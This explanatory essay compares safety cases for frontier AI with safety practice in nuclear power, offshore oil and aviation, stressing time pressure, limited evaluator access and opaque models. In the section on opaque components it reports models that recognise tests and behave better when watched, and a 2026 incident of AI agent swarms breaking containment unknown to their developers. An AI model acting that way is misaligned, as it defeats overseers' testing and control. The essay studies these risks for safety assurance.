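# Safety cases for frontier AI under time pressure, compared with conventional safety engineering

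## What a safety case is and how frontier AI came to use it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases to show a regulator, and themselves, that they know what could go wrong and have dealt with it. Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The two fields differ most in pace. Engineers developed safety cases for machines that take years to design and stay in use for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and has few specialists and little time for testing before each decision.

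AI researchers later borrowed their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 calls for "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing, understandable and sound, and must show that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. The definition appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online manual for people who buy and manage military equipment. The ministry distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a project milestone. Evidence may include test results, calculations, past experience and expert judgement. The case is known as a through-life safety case because work on it begins while the equipment is still a concept and continues through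 manufacture and service.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system has some property, and a safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes three parts of an assurance case. The claim is what the author asserts, the evidence is the set of facts the author relies on, and the argument is the reason those facts are enough to support the claim. Older standards mostly list the evidence a manufacturer must produce without stating why that evidence is enough, so the explicit argument is the main novelty.

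A household pressure cooker, with imaginary test figures, shows how the parts fit together:

- Claim: this cooker will not burst when a household uses it as the manual directs.
    - Argument: a vessel bursts only if the pressure inside exceeds its strength, so it is enough to show that the strength exceeds the highest pressure in use.
        - Evidence: all 30 vessels in a burst test held at 6 bar.
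        - Subclaim: the pressure in use never exceeds 2 bar.
            - Argument: the valve lets steam out faster than the most powerful household hob can produce it.
                - Evidence: in 500 trials on such a hob, the valve opened every time and the pressure stayed below 2 bar.

The reasoning at the top is close to a proof. If the vessel is stronger than any pressure it meets, it cannot burst. The uncertainty is lower down, where the maker generalizes from tests. Thirty vessels held, but the next may have a flawed weld. Rushby calls such steps inductive because they strongly suggest a conclusion without proving it. He proposes that reviewers weigh each piece of evidence against a threshold, then hold the reasoning above it to the standard of deductive logic. This would confine all the doubt to the bottom of the tree. Current practice is less strict, and he leaves open whether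 engineers could meet that standard.

Suppose all 500 trials used plain water. Lentils foam, and foam can clog a valve. The test results are still true, but the lower argument fails because trials with water don't support a conclusion about cooking. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument. The maker can answer this one by repeating the trials with lentils or fitting a second valve, or can retreat to a narrower claim and print a warning in the manual. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards, which are conditions of a system that could lead to harm. Engineers can search an argument for defeaters as systematically as they search a design for hazards. He recommends this search as a remedy for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for facts that support what one already believes.

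Two notations for drawing these trees are widely used. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the 1990s, and the British consultancy Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The notations differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, but their users' habits differ more. CAE practitioners tend to write out at length why each step holds, while a GSN diagram is meant to convey the overall argument at a glance. Rushby criticizes both for leaving some meanings undefined, including how to read an assumption. This becomes a practical problem once a case is too large for one person, because one team may rely on another's subclaim with a different understanding of when it applies.

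### Prescribed measures and stated goals

Prescriptive regulation, an older approach to safety, also began with pressure vessels. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, so the US Steamboat Act of 1852 required a safety valve and a hydrostatic test, in which the tester fills the boiler with water under pressure. Under this approach, the law names the measure and an inspector checks that it is in place. The early boiler laws, together with the inspections and engineering codes that grew up around them, seem to have helped a good deal. Rushby reports that British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade ending in 1875 to 317 in the decade ending in 1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though working pressures had risen.

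Prescriptive safety rules tend to come late because regulators learn mostly from accidents. The delay had become severe by 1972, when a British government committee under Lord Robens reviewed safety law. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, a retrospective on the committee's report, recounts that the law then consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments. A new regulation for factories, offices or shops took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

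Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods open. Parliament adopted much of this in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. A prescriptive rule for the pressure cooker might specify the valve's diameter, while a goal-based rule would require that the vessel not burst, and the maker would have to supply the tree.

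Goal-based regulation has not replaced prescriptive rules everywhere, and the record does not show that it should. Makers of airliner software follow a guideline called DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and gives no explicit rationale for them. Writing in 2015, Rushby could find no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than faulty requirements for it. But confidence in the guideline rests on long experience with similar aircraft, so it carries over poorly to a new kind of system, where an explicit argument matters more.

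### As low as reasonably practicable

A goal also needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. British law generally asks operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the test to staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The operator may omit a safety measure only after showing that the sacrifice would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

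ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a measure costs C and the reduction in risk is worth B, ordinary analysis justifies the measure when B is greater than C. Under ALARP, the operator must adopt it unless C is greater than kB, where k is above one and grows with the size of the risk. HSE gives no formula for k, and its examples are extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

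Most cases don't require this calculation, because inspectors compare what the operator has done with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have any, the operator has to weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. The court counted time as a sacrifice, alongside money and trouble. An operator may therefore leave out a measure because of the delay it would cause, but only if that delay is grossly out of proportion to the risk the measure would remove. HSE accepts that an accident can still happen even when the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

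### From reactors to oil platforms, cars and hospitals

British nuclear regulators were asking for safety assessments before Robens reported. The government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate in 1959. *Licensing and regulatory control of thermal power reactors in the United Kingdom* describes how the Nuclear Installations Acts of 1965 and 1969 required a site licence to build or operate a reactor, and how the inspectorate assessed the safety of proposed plants, then followed them through construction and operation. Its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), makes an adequate safety case a condition of the licence. According to ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the operator may choose the format, but an inspector must be able to follow "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". The case is largely a statement of intent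 at the design stage and needs far more analysis and evidence by the time the plant runs.

Chemical plants came next. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people, and HSE drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case. Before those rules took effect, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, and the European Community drew on the British draft when it wrote a directive requiring a "safety report".

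The offshore oil industry still used the older approach on 6 July 1988, when gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the public inquiry under Lord Cullen blamed failures of communication and weak management (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had already been successfully prosecuted, but the system gave too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, and that the department had raised their pay by 23 per cent because it was struggling to recruit.

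Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that every operator should submit a safety case, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted it. He expected the new regulations mainly to set goals, with some detailed rules left in place. The government agreed and made the regulations in 1992. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that, after a transitional period, it became unlawful from the end of November 1995 to operate an installation without an accepted safety case. That was more than seven years after the fire. HSE put the industry's compliance costs up to then at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

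Rushby notes that reportable offshore accidents in British waters fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. It is harder to tell how much of the fall was due to safety cases. HSE commissioned a survey of 21 companies, in which nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Managers broadly supported the idea of safety cases, though many found the process too bureaucratic, and one objected to writing separate cases for identically designed installations.

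The method spread beyond these industries. *Assurance Case Guidance*, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, covers standards and practice for medicine, cars, rail, aviation and defence as well as nuclear power and oil. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began asking manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, for safety cases. Britain extended the requirement to high-rise residential buildings in 2023, after the Grenfell Tower fire.

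### The stages of a frontier model's life

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the developer's computers adjust these values to make the network better at predicting text, much of it from the web. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a typical network with a trillion parameters, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The trained network holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use.

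Reinforcement learning (RL) runs come next. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards it for succeeding, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings of its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. A developer may do several runs, and each can add skills or change how the model behaves. Nobody specifies all these skills in advance, the way a designer specifies the strength of a steel beam, so the developer learns much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards.

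Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins before the public knows the model exists. Employees may use the model to write software or to automate part of the company's AI research. At release, outsiders gain access, either through the developer's servers or by downloading the parameters. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model, while a second AI system checks for misuse and alerts a member of staff. A company might therefore want to justify several decisions before the final decision to release the model to the public, as well as the release itself.

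### How the idea entered AI in 2024

By early 2024, researchers and legislators were calling on AI developers to show that their systems were safe, but without spelling out what would count as showing it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) offered the first detailed answer. It adapted a method called failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail.

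Clymer and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure. The developer first defines the decision at hand and the whole system, including supporting software and human reviewers. It then replaces the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's parameters leaving the company's servers. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will obey the terms of service. It divides the system into subsystems, estimates the risk from each one acting alone, and finally looks for harm that could arise from several acting together. The aim is to show that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period of use is below a threshold, such as the paper's example of 0.1 per cent. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types, ranging from a model's lack of dangerous skills to the advice of trusted AI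 systems. They also wanted reviewers to read a "risk case", which sets out the reasons for thinking the system dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

The same year, Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), a government body that tests frontier models, announced a research programme on safety cases. It quoted the Ministry of Defence's definition and argued that safety cases suited a fast-moving field because developers taking different approaches could each fit one to their own methods. Anthropic's draft policy for more capable models already included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's listed a safety case tested by a red team, a group whose job is to break the protections. AISI judged that tests showing a lack of dangerous capability were enough for the models of the time, but thought that nobody could yet write a full safety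 case for much more capable ones. It planned instead to produce "sketches" that would set out in detail the argument and evidence a particular safety method would need, with guesses where the research did not yet exist.

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, followed in October with the fullest account of what a safety case might do for AI governance. In the process they pictured, the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and company leaders or a regulator use it to decide whether to go ahead. They also hoped safety cases would expose gaps in safety frameworks, the company-wide policies that sixteen AI companies had by then promised to publish. For example, if a framework requires extra protection once a model reaches some level of skill, a safety case would have to explain why a model just below that level is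 safe enough. In their sketch, "safe enough" means less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.

Buhl and colleagues' argument for safety cases over fixed rules resembles Robens's. Rules cost developers less to follow, and outsiders can more easily check that a regulator applies them consistently. Safety cases have the advantage when experts do not know which measures work and when developers know more than regulators. Buhl and colleagues thought both conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI. *Safety Cases*, a later AISI paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, linked the method to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies had made their promises about frameworks.

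Much of this hope rested on flexibility, since a safety case can cover a new kind of model without a new law. That flexibility does not by itself shorten the work of writing and checking a case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that most practitioners believe safety cases work, but that there was little empirical evidence for this and that critics blame safety cases for creating false assurance. They also noted that AI lacked an established method for writing the cases, techniques for assuring the safety of far more capable systems, and enough people and procedures to review the results.

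## Time, staff and knowledge: established industries and frontier AI compared

Approval takes years in most of the industries that already write safety cases. British regulators assessed the EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point, from 2007 to 2012. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, and three to five for an altered version of an existing one. Automated cars are a much younger technology, but the project Google started in 2009, which became Waymo, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020. Medical devices come closest to the pace of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 180 days to review a high-risk device, though the manufacturer has usually spent years on design and clinical trials before that review.

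AI developers mostly set their own timetable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Few outsiders examine such models before release. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026, and one of them, Apollo Research, planned to send a team of six for four months.

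| Field | From design to approval | Between major design changes | Operating experience | Specialist staff | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (Britain) | About 5 years to assess the EPR design | Decades; operators review a plant's safety every 10 years | Roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide | Over 600 at ONR | ONR, through the site licence |
| Large aircraft (US) | 5 to 9 years for a new type (FAA) | 20 years between the last two generations of the Boeing 737 | Over 30 million airline flights a year worldwide | About 1,300 in the FAA's certification service (2019) | The FAA |
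| Offshore installations (Britain) | Operator submits the safety case at least 6 months before production starts | Decades; full review of the case at least every 5 years | North Sea production since 1967 | 60 government inspectors (1990) | HSE, by not accepting the case |
| Automated cars (US) | 11 years for Waymo | About 4 years between Waymo's last two hardware generations; software changes more often | Over 100 million driverless miles at Waymo by late 2025 | Under 800 at the federal road-safety agency, for all vehicles (2024) | States such as California, through permits |
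| Medical devices (US) | 180-day review of a high-risk device, after years of development | Varies; a significant change can need a new submission | For infusion pumps alone, about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 to 2009 | About 2,000 in the FDA's device centre | The FDA |
| Frontier AI | No set period; testing has taken from days to months | 2.5 months from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (Cotra) | Often only months before a successor arrives | Four outside organisations at OpenAI, one with a team of six (Mowshowitz) | The developer, unless a government steps in under other laws |

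The staff figures are only roughly comparable. Most of the regulators' figures cover a whole agency or department, and far fewer people work on any one design. Manufacturers also employ many safety engineers of their own. The last row does not include AI developers' internal safety teams.

### Speed

*WeirdML* is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* lists ten models released between June 2023 and February 2026, each scoring higher than the one before. The gaps between releases average about three and a half months, and the last five gaps average two months. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so no single company replaced its best model that often. But if a developer spends three months on a safety case, a competitor may well have released a stronger model by the end.

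A version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 on tasks of about twelve hours. Yet the numbering suggests a minor revision, which the FAA would treat as an amendment. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

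The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, whereas testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. Until recently, external testers often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the company may have used the model internally for some time. Apollo Research adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

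*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact parameters, and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and an auditor could waive it in an emergency. Training could continue during the wait, because annawang fears that blocking it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. A 10-day wait would be a new restriction, which suggests that current waits can be shorter. Even 90 days is half the time the FDA has to review a high-risk device.

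### What METR's doubling time measures

The best-known measure of how fast the models themselves change is METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and works out or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

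P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

*b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so the horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which may be minutes, or how long anyone could safely leave it unsupervised. With *b* set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of three hours or less.

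Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a slower doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, at which the horizon grows to between three and four times its length in a year. If the newer rate holds, the horizon will more than double during Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI.

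The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, since some people failed their tasks and some tasks had no successful human attempt. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which might bias the doubling time too.

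On *WeirdML*'s problems the horizon doubled about every 4.8 months, not far from METR's rate, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon of nearly 38 hours, compared with about 12 on METR's tasks. This difference complicates safety cases, because a claim that a model is still too weak to cause some harm depends on its level of skill. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which is longer than the gap between many releases.

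Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

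A larger doubt is whether models can do work that no program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still rated "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Everyday work in companies also looks harder than the test tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports estimates by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data from Google and OpenAI. At 80 per cent success, Naam put the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

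The 3.6-month figure describes progress on well-defined technical tasks. It doesn't measure how quickly AI is becoming able to do every job or cause every kind of harm. But some of the harms developers worry about involve such tasks. Breaking into a computer system, for example, is technical work with a checkable result, and an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a model that succeeds every time.

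### Resources

A team of six working for four months does two person-years of work. Britain also had few offshore inspectors before Piper Alpha, but they worked with stable designs. An evaluator who learns the quirks of one frontier model may have to start on another before the report on the first is published.

The tests have become expensive. In 2024 many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of extending METR's kind of test. Having two specialists each spend 32 hours on each of 50 new tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars, before counting the work of writing the tasks. A large AI company can afford that, but finding 20 specialists to work full-time for a month may be harder. The resulting test might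 be useful for only a few generations of models.

Access is also scarce, and it doesn't depend on budgets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the four-month pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. Nuclear operators also have trade secrets, but ONR can withhold permission from an operator that doesn't show it enough. OpenAI's agreements are voluntary, and Mowshowitz points out that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

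Operating experience is harder to compare. A popular AI model may handle more conversations in a day than a reactor operator could log events in a lifetime, but experience in the older industries carries over better. What an airline learns from one flight applies to other aircraft of the same type. An AI developer can reuse its monitoring tools and its knowledge of past failures, but it has weaker grounds for assuming that a new model will fail in the same ways as the old one.

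AI developers also have little shared method to work from. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* observes that few companies try to publish safety cases, mostly because they take a lot of work and their value is unclear, and that people don't agree on good methodology or on when a case is adequate. Without recognised good practice, a developer usually has to argue from first principles, which takes longer when time is already short.

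### Opaque components and adversaries

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the emphasis on safety cases may lead people to rely on bad analogies with other fields, as he wrote in his thread of short notes, *Buck's Shortform*. If safety engineering were the wrong model for frontier AI, more time and staff would help only so much.

Shlegeris argues that although an airliner contains an immense number of parts, safety engineers understand each one and can test it. Their difficulty is managing the whole assembly so that it fails rarely enough under realistic conditions. In an AI system, he thinks, the surrounding software is fairly simple, and the difficulty is with one component, the model, which nobody understands well. He adds that the risks AI companies want to cover with safety cases all involve an adversary, which may be a person misusing the model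 or the model itself.

Some of the calculations that safety engineers rely on don't hold against an adversary. Suppose a plant has two independent gas alarms and each misses one leak in a thousand. Both will miss about one leak in a million, because a leak that escapes the first alarm is no more likely than any other to escape the second. But a burglar who knows about two burglar alarms will look for a way past both, and the one-in-a-million figure is very little help in judging whether one exists. Testing has the same problem, because some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, whereas inspecting a weld doesn't change how it performs.

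Recent events lend the argument some weight. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review* that, over the summer of 2026, swarms of AI agents built by leading companies broke out of containment and disrupted parts of the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. This shows that a developer can't assume its system will stay within the containment described in its safety case, though it doesn't show that the agents meant harm.

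Researchers disagree about how opaque the models are. The same report describes a post in which Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argues that researchers have misread structures that are quite orderly. His example is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata found that it was detecting a V shape that cars and cats share, although it had looked like evidence of a hopeless tangle. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's inner workings. If Hilton is even roughly right, nobody is close to being able to inspect a model the way an engineer inspects a valve.

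### Replies to the objection

In the same thread, Adam Scholl accepted that nobody yet knows how to keep AI systems from becoming adversarial, but he called this a missing skill rather than a permanent feature of the field. He said that gaining this skill was traditionally the main aim of alignment research. He found the comparison with aircraft useful because its failure shows how far AI is from the level of risk people normally accept. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was horrifying. Scholl also doubted that AI systems are simple in any sense that matters. Whether a model's goals are stable, for instance, seemed to him more complicated than any part of an aircraft.

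Another participant thought that developers could write a useful safety case even for a powerful and largely opaque model, provided it was not arbitrarily powerful. The case would combine several kinds of evidence, such as restrictions and monitoring strong enough to contain a model that tries to cause harm, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. It might bring the risk down to between 1 and 5 per cent, a level the participant called horrifying too. That is far above the one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but this doesn't explain such a large gap.

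A commenter called Orpheus16 argued that safety cases would be useful whether or not the analogy with aircraft holds, because companies that had to show an acceptable level of risk would have a reason to invest in safety research and would feel less pressure to race. Orpheus16 also saw no obvious reason why the method could not cover adversaries. Shlegeris answered that, as far as he knew, industries facing high-stakes adversaries don't generally have to prove in advance that the risk is low, so advocates should not present the idea as standard practice.

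Richard Ngo worried that a law requiring companies to do whatever satisfies the regulator would give the regulator wide discretion and so expose it to political pressure. A fixed list of measures is less flexible but harder to weaken through such pressure. Robens's approach has the same weakness, which presumably matters more when the companies are rich and governments want their products. Seth Herd suggested starting with safety cases for weak models, which are easy to make, so that the requirement would already be normal when a model first failed to meet it. Shlegeris doubted that anyone could make companies wait at that point, given international competition.

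The replies narrow Shlegeris's objection but leave much of it unanswered. A tree of claims, arguments and evidence can include a claim about an adversary as easily as one about a pressure cooker. But much of the evidence that engineers would normally put at the bottom of the tree does not carry over, especially failure rates from random trials and records of past use. Shlegeris also describes safety engineering a little narrowly, since the field has long studied how teams behave and how organisations go wrong, as the Piper Alpha inquiry did. Still, an attacker, unlike a careless manager, is looking for gaps in the defences.

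OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It attributes the difficulty of matching aviation or nuclear power to a different cause, the new complexity that emerges at each level of capability. That complexity would be a problem even if no one had hostile intentions. It is also partly a problem of speed, because each new level arrives so soon after the last.

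### Safety arguments in computer security

Computer security specialists have adapted the safety case into the security assurance case, which allows for an attacker. The author lists what is worth protecting, describes who might attack it and with what resources, and argues that the defences will hold against that attacker. The conclusion applies only to the attacker described. A lock that is adequate against a thief with a screwdriver may be useless against one with an angle grinder. A newly discovered technique can suddenly invalidate the argument, even though the system has not changed.

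Shlegeris, citing a survey by Alexander and colleagues, judged security assurance cases experimental and not generally recommended. A later review of 51 papers, *Security assurance cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2021), is broadly consistent with that. It found plenty on why such cases matter, but little practical help with building and maintaining one, and few properly validated methods. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, has nonetheless required a "cybersecurity case" since 2021. AI developers can therefore borrow this form of argument from computer security, but it doesn't have a long record of success there. Shlegeris doesn't think security is a close match for AI either, since its practitioners also spend most of their effort managing complexity.

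### What more time or money would change

Slower releases would remove several of these differences. Evaluators could finish testing one model before the next appeared, and reviewers could read the safety case before the release decision. The developer would also gain months of experience with an unchanged model. Nuclear power and aviation get much of their advantage from having this time.

Money would pay for longer test tasks, more computing power for evaluators and better salaries, but it increases the supply of specialists only slowly. Britain's offshore inspectorate struggled to recruit even though it could hire from an established body of engineers. Neither money nor time gives an evaluator the right to see redacted evidence or to refuse permission. If they choose to, a company can grant access and a legislature can require it within a few weeks.

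Only research can make the models less opaque. Extra time helps if people spend it on that research and the research succeeds, as Scholl hopes and Cammarata's critics doubt. A developer that tests the same opaque model for a year instead of a month will find more of its faults, but will still be judging it only by its behaviour.

Attackers will remain even if the research goes well. Banks have had decades and large budgets to secure their computers, and criminals still look for ways in. With more time, an AI developer could invite more people to attack its safeguards and fix the weaknesses they find, but it would still have to specify in its safety case which attackers the case covers, and revise the case when a stronger one appeared.

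## How deadlines and budgets have weakened safety cases in established industries

Engineers in older industries have more time than AI developers, but they also work to deadlines and budgets. Two aviation disasters show how this pressure can damage a safety argument. Britain's Ministry of Defence and its contractors spent four years on a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, and missed the fire hazard that later killed 14 people. Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to react quickly to a fault, although one of its own test pilots had reacted too slowly.

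### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. A fire warning came 11 minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within another minute, the fire had burned through the pressurised hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air.

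The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The flaws had existed for years when work on the safety case began in 2001, and he judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

According to the review's executive summary, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, listed and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. A project team at the ministry dealt with the outstanding hazards in the third phase, which it finished in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance puts the cost at £400,000.

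When BAE Systems handed over its work on the Nimrod safety case in 2004, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "Open" and 30 per cent were "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer, and that many of the open entries contained little more than a vague recommendation to do more. The customer's project team could have found this out from the reports but did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

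The project team then classed H73, one of the open hazards, as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident would never finally be known, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

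Haddon-Cave concluded that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as mere paperwork. He also blamed the ministry's finances. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years, while wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on its aircraft. The letter that gave the project team's leader responsibility for airworthiness mentioned it in the last of 31 paragraphs. One former senior officer told the review that people had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 their careers depended on controlling their budgets.

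The cuts also removed people who might have caught the mistakes. Until 2000 the air force had a chief engineer, who regularly cross-examined the officers in charge of each type of aircraft. The ministry abolished the post, and the remaining audits mostly covered procedure. Auditors called the project team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust" in February 2004 and praised the team's management of its hazard log in September 2005.

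Four years should have been enough to assess one type of aircraft, especially one already in service. The project seems to have lacked the attention of experienced people, because their superiors rewarded them for something else. A longer deadline would not have changed that. Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure partly explained the failures of individuals but did not excuse them.

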